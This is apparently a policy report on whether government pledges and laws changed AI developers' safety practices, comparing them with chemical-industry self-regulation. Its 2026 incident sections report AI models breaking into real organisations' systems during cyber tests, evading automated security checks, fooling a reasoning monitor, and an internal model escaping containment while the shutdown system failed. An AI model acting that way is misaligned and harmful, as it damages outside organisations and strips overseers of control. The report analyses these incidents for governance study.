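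OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to explain to regulators how it meets Californian and European rules, was even less suited to the Hugging Face breach. It applies to models OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The main cause of the breach was a research model that OpenAI had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

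According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team found unusual activity by its models, Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attack on their side, and the two teams then made contact. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its models as responsible on 21 July, 12 days after the attack began.

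OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its teams had seen agents misbehaving in late May but did not raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. The Seoul signatories had promised to assign clear responsibility for managing risks, and OpenAI appears to have failed to do so here. Its technical report on the incident includes a plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response.

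In these accounts, government had no part in discovering the breach. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena. OpenAI published its technical report that month, but it had said in an update on 29 July that it was preparing one, so the letter did not prompt the decision to publish. Representative Greg Casar also asked OpenAI for the logs of the agents' actions. OpenAI referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and other published material, which his office called "insufficient".

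OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but had put less effort into avoiding people.

### Anthropic searches its records

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

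The damage seems to have been limited. One model obtained login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran.

Anthropic told the public only a week after starting its search. The long delay came before the search began. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, which is a good argument for making incident reports public. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, in confidence, Anthropic might not have known to look, and New York's confidential reports carry the same risk.

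In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It mainly blamed a faulty test setup, in which the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access but the test machines were online. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs.

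Anthropic's experiments support the later view. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models said before acting, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

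The incidents also show that even an honest, timely system card can warn only of dangers the developer has found. Anthropic had disclosed milder forms of both behaviours in earlier cards, but its audits before release did not reveal how severe the behaviours could become.

### Safeguards that began at release

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the safety framework cover the risk? | Partly: it tracked hacking ability, but had its strictest rules for development only at the Critical level | Anthropic's July account does not mention its framework |
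| Who noticed? | Security teams at both companies | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time from the incident to public disclosure | 12 days from the start of the attack | Over three months for the earliest of the first three; about eight months for the fourth |
| Government's part in the discovery | None reported | None reported |

In a separate case, the British government's AI Security Institute did find unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests, and it reported them on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

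Developers had invested in safeguards for their public products, as governments had asked, but switched them off for testing. Those safeguards would probably have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI found that the settings used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into systems by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its first three incidents.

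The companies had the same good reason to do so as the British institute has in its own tests. But they then depended on the test environment to contain the model, and the pledges of 2023 and 2024 barely cover test environments. Testing, which governments had treated mainly as a way to reduce risk, had also become a source of risk by 2026.

Some failures would have been dangerous at any stage. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

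### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced the pause on 18 August. It also held back its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models would behave as intended. If its staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are now expected to stop the activity.

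These measures did not stop an internal research model from getting out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, and the system for shutting it down failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks later, OpenAI says it used its strongest models to attack its new defences and they still found ways to reach the internet. Training now takes place offline, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

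During the September pause, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. This is one of the clearest public cases of a developer shelving a planned product because of safety test results.

OpenAI also wants the documentation it has proposed for frontier training runs to become full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules in late September. In November it gave Apollo Research, METR and two other outside groups a secure workspace inside the company, under terms that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication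 (see OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Outsiders in that position could check whether staff follow the safety cases they write.

The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It also says the team's framework dates mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

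Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August, saying that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training. Its confidence looks premature, because a few weeks later it concluded that its models had been reckless.

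OpenAI's pauses also weaken the argument that competition prevents a company from pausing alone. OpenAI paused twice in two months while its main competitor carried on, and it remained among the leaders. However, both pauses lasted about two weeks or less, so they do not show that a company would accept a delay of six months or a year.

### Did a pledge or law require any of this?

| What OpenAI did | Closest existing requirement | Did it clearly apply? |
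|---|---|---|
| Restricted work on Astra in August | Its own framework, which California requires it to follow | Partly: the company acted before it was sure the model was Critical |
| Paused other training in August and September | The EU Code's rules on managing risk during development | No: the Code does not prescribe a pause, and lawyers dispute how far the AI Act covers research |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The Seoul and EU rules against releasing a model with unacceptable risk | Only if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable, which it has not said |
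| Began work on safety cases | The EU Code's report justifying each release | No: safety cases would come earlier, before training continues |

California's law comes closest to having compelled OpenAI to act, because it makes the company's own framework binding. But deception is not among the three dangers the framework tracks, and a model can deceive its users without being unusually capable in any of those three areas. OpenAI appears to have held GPT-6.1 Astra to a stricter standard than the one it had published.

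OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another breach soon after the Hugging Face incident would have been very costly. The White House, the European Commission and the state attorneys general were also putting pressure on OpenAI, though none of them is known to have ordered a pause.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set itself deadlines for reporting future ones: six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The earliest incident dated from the previous October. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a researcher at the company, said that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed. He was right about public disclosure, but OpenAI had already signed the EU's Code of Practice,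 which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to officials. Most of the six were probably too minor for the Code, so OpenAI's new rule does add something. However, it sets no deadline for the most complex cases, which may well include the worst ones.

### What two indices measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers' overall safety practices using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. A panel of outside experts grades each company in several areas, and the institute averages the results. In the index's first three editions, most of the companies improved modestly.

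| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | F | D |

The panel and the questions change between editions, so a rise of half a grade may not reflect any change at the company. Zhipu's fall to an F and recovery within a year suggest that the lower grades are unstable. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, though outside experts award the grades.

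By contrast, the average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, while xAI scored 14. The researchers had revised their criteria, which accounts for some of the fall, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

The two results are compatible, because the Stanford index covers much more than safety, including training data, computing power and how people use a model. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything the researchers ask for, but not that IBM's models are the safest.

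Neither index could have predicted the incidents of 2026. Claude models had already broken into real companies' systems when the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic the best mark for its safety framework in mid-2026, but Anthropic did not discover the break-ins until July.

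## Would developers have done this without governments?

The leading developers would probably have tested their models and published system cards anyway, since they had started doing both before any government asked. Most of the companies that followed them would probably have written safety frameworks later, or not at all.

A firmer answer is hard to reach. The companies most willing to sign a pledge may be the ones that were already careful, so their good conduct afterwards is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. Governments also copied much of what they asked for from the leading companies, so a practice that matches a pledge may be older than the pledge. Other pressures were growing at the same time. Customers wanted dependable products, European legislation was coming, and public failures did more damage as more people used the models.

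Four kinds of evidence help answer this question: when companies acted, whether signatories did more than similar companies that had not signed, whether company documents follow a government's wording, and what insiders say about their companies' reasons. Any one of these can be misleading, so the case for government influence is strongest where several support it.

### When did companies publish their frameworks?

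If the Seoul deadline changed what companies did, their first frameworks should cluster around it. METR counts twelve frameworks, which this table groups by when they first appeared.

| Period | Months | First frameworks | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024, before the Seoul summit | 9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| June to December 2024 | 7 | 2 | 0.3 |
| January to March 2025, around the deadline of 10 February | 3 | 7 | 2.3 |
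| April to December 2025 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Companies published at the same slow rate for seven months after the summit as before it, so the promise alone did not speed up publication. The rate then rose about eightfold for three months, and at least five of the seven frameworks published in that period appeared in February. If the nine later companies had each picked a month at random between June 2024 and December 2025, we would expect one or two to publish in those three months. The odds of seven or more doing so are about 1 in 15,000. Companies watch each other, so their choices were not independent and the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation.

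European law is the most serious rival explanation. Large developers knew they would soon need a framework under the EU's rules. But those duties began only in August 2025, and no signatory published its first framework that summer. European law therefore can't explain why so many frameworks appeared in February, though it may help explain why companies agreed to write one at all, since a company that needed one by August lost little by finishing six months early.

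Seoul may have affected when the largest developers published their frameworks more than whether they did. California law would have required them to publish by January 2026, so the summit perhaps brought publication forward by up to eleven months. This assumes that lawmakers would have written the same rules without the Seoul frameworks to draw on, which is doubtful. Smaller developers might never have had to publish a framework.

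Imitation fits the dates less well. Once three leading developers had frameworks, a rival without one may have looked careless, but that pressure would have built gradually. Developers may also have been responding to growing danger. METR notes that OpenAI judged versions of its deep research tool, before safeguards, to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That might have worried other developers, but it is unlikely to explain why Amazon, G42 and Meta published their frameworks in the same month.

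The deadline had limits: of the seventeen signatories that had no framework when the summit opened, only nine, or 53%, produced one.

The deadline also seems to have mattered little to a company that already had a framework. METR lists eight revisions of Anthropic's policy between October 2024 and mid-2026. Only one, in February 2026, came out in the same month as a summit, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause that month.

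### Did signatories do more than other companies?

Economists often study voluntary programmes with a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change among companies that joined and subtract the change among similar companies that did not:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened to both groups anyway, such as those caused by a new technology or a shift in public opinion. The remaining difference is the programme's effect, provided that the two groups would have changed in the same way without it.

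Among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments, the number with a framework rose from 3 to 12, or from 15% to 60%. METR found no framework from any other company, so the share among non-signatories stayed at zero. The formula gives an effect of 45 percentage points.

That figure is almost certainly too high. Nearly all the leading Western developers had signed, and the best-known companies that hadn't were Chinese, such as DeepSeek, and faced a different government and different rules. Four companies also joined after the summit, and some of them may have signed because they had already decided to publish.

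Even this rough calculation is not possible for the White House promises, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that signed them, and only once. The Frontier Model Forum's six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%, but this gap may only reflect which companies chose to join the forum.

### Do the documents follow governments' wording?

A document written to a government's specification is good evidence that the government caused it. Before the Bletchley summit, seven developers responded to the same nine headings set by the British government. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) appeared on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Anthropic would have had no reason to write a compliance framework without the law. But it had endorsed the bill and already had a safety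 framework for more than two years, so the new document is weak evidence of whether the law changed its testing.

The Seoul frameworks are harder to judge because, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a later framework resembles the commitments, its writers may have followed the governments or copied Anthropic.

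Every signatory had promised to stop both developing and releasing a model if it could not control the model's risks, but of the nine companies that published after the summit, only G42, Meta and Microsoft set conditions for halting both. The deadline apparently influenced when these companies published more than what they were willing to write.

### What do insiders say?

Executives do credit governments, but often for something other than a change in safety practice. Transformer reported that Shannon Kellogg, a policy executive at Amazon, said in 2024 that the White House commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and with governments globally. That statement is about Amazon's dealings with officials, not about a test that Amazon ran or a release that it delayed.

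Kellogg also had an incentive not to criticize a government that was deciding whether to regulate Amazon. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who didn't share that incentive, told Transformer that companies had adopted the "trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through.

OpenAI admitted that its engineers had thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were harmless until American government testers exploited them. This account is more convincing because it embarrasses the company. There is no comparable admission about pledges, since no leading developer has publicly said that it would have released a dangerous model if it had not signed one.

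### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried something similar from 1989, and researchers have much better data on the results. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the American industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers set their own thresholds. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

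In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used a federal register to which factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

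Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, although the industry's total emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half. Judging the programme by the timing of that fall alone could therefore have overstated its effect. Members improved more slowly in one statistical model, and in another, which removes lasting differences between companies, the gap was not statistically significant. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards the companies that had not joined.

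Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. Some may have wanted advice, and others may have wanted cover.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that the second model depended on the few plants whose membership changed and on unreliable production figures. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80. They tried to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining by looking at the circumstances of a company's other plants. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

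The published version was less favourable to the programme than King and Lenox's study. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year.

The same two economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, estimated that it prevented only 0.66, or roughly 15% on the same baseline. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest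 that membership reduced accidents.

One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, voluntary promises in AI may work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as an agent that ignores a customer's instructions, than against harms that fall mainly on strangers.

King and Lenox thought industry self-regulation needed an informed outsider with the power to punish. They pointed to nuclear power, where the industry's own safety institute twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes depend on impartial checks and on either outside pressure or the threat of regulation.

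Outside certification alone seems to have done little for Responsible Care, which made it compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. This is discouraging for the White House Accord of 2026, which relies on outside auditors but has no penalty.

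### Programmes that governments ran

AI developers made their pledges to governments, so the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 Program may be a closer parallel than Responsible Care, which was the industry's own programme. In 1991 the agency invited companies to cut emissions of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 joined, and the agency announced that the country had met the final target a year early.

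In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), Vidovic and Khanna examined 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had joined the 33/50 Program, a voluntary scheme to cut pollution. Emissions fell, but no more at facilities that had made their own commitment than at those that had not. The evidence on such programmes is mixed, according to Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton's review, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016). An early study had found that companies in the 33/50 Program did cut emissions more than others. Later researchers blamed the weak results on a rule that let companies count reductions they had made before the programme began. The White House commitments had the same weakness, since OpenAI and Anthropic could fulfil the red-teaming promise with a practice they had already adopted.

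Griffiths and colleagues also studied an Ohio programme whose results may be more encouraging. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest polluters to set themselves targets, and 44 accepted. Emissions fell significantly at the invited facilities, whether or not they joined. Participants made significantly larger cuts than non-participants in the pollutants that the Clean Air Act already regulated.

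Official attention may therefore influence companies that never sign anything, and comparing signatories with non-signatories would miss this effect. DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul, later wrote a policy that used European legal terms. The Clean Air Act result also suggests that a voluntary programme may work better alongside a law than in place of one.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

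The biggest difference between AI safety and factory pollution is that AI safety is harder to measure. American factories must report their emissions every year, but there is no similar record of how dangerous each AI model is. Researchers can count frameworks, tests and published reports, but these are only steps towards safety. The catastrophes governments fear are so rare that a few years without one wouldn't show that models had become safer.

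There are also too few developers for the same statistical analysis. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, while the Seoul commitments had twenty signatories, of which perhaps half a dozen trained the most capable models. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no companies outside it for comparison.

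Responsible Care and the AI pledges may also have drawn different kinds of company. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier firms, so simply comparing members with non-members could understate the programme's effect. The early AI signatories seem to have been companies whose practices already matched the pledges, so the same comparison probably overstates what the pledges achieved.

No government laboratory tested the safeguards of Responsible Care's members, so the studies of chemical companies are a better guide to the effects of pledges than to the effects of government testing.

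### The strongest case that governments mattered

The best evidence that government pressure made a difference comes from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All three signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and that October the British government asked each of them for a policy on capability scaling. They had plenty of money and staff, and Anthropic had already published an example they could copy. Yet none of them published a framework until February 2025, when the first firm deadline fell. Without that deadline, they might well have waited until the law required a framework.

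Government testers also found flaws that developers had overlooked or dismissed, and AISI gave away its testing software. A company could have paid for similar software but would have had less reason to share it with its critics.

On this view, it also matters little that governments invented few of the practices. A safety practice that only three companies follow protects the public only from those companies' models, so persuading nine more to adopt it would be an achievement.

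### The strongest case that they mostly ratified existing practice

Developers and non-profits invented most of what governments later requested. At the AI Seoul Summit, companies promised to follow "current industry best practice", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Companies that already followed best practice had to change very little to keep that promise.

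The followers' frameworks also matter less than their number suggests, because most are not publicly known to have changed a decision. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in 2026, though no pledge clearly required it to.

This second case is the stronger one for the three leading developers' practices, except for the flaws that government testers found. It is weaker for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had the same examples available for over a year and did not publish.

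The prospect of regulation can also influence companies before a government acts, so what they did earlier is not necessarily what they would have done without governments. Griffiths and colleagues list delaying or influencing regulation among the reasons companies join voluntary programmes, and companies can have the same motive before a programme exists. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, two months after companies made their promises to the White House and three months after Sunak announced his summit, so political pressure may have contributed to it. Outside red-teaming is a clearer example of what a developer will do unprompted, because OpenAI began recruiting its testers in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT.
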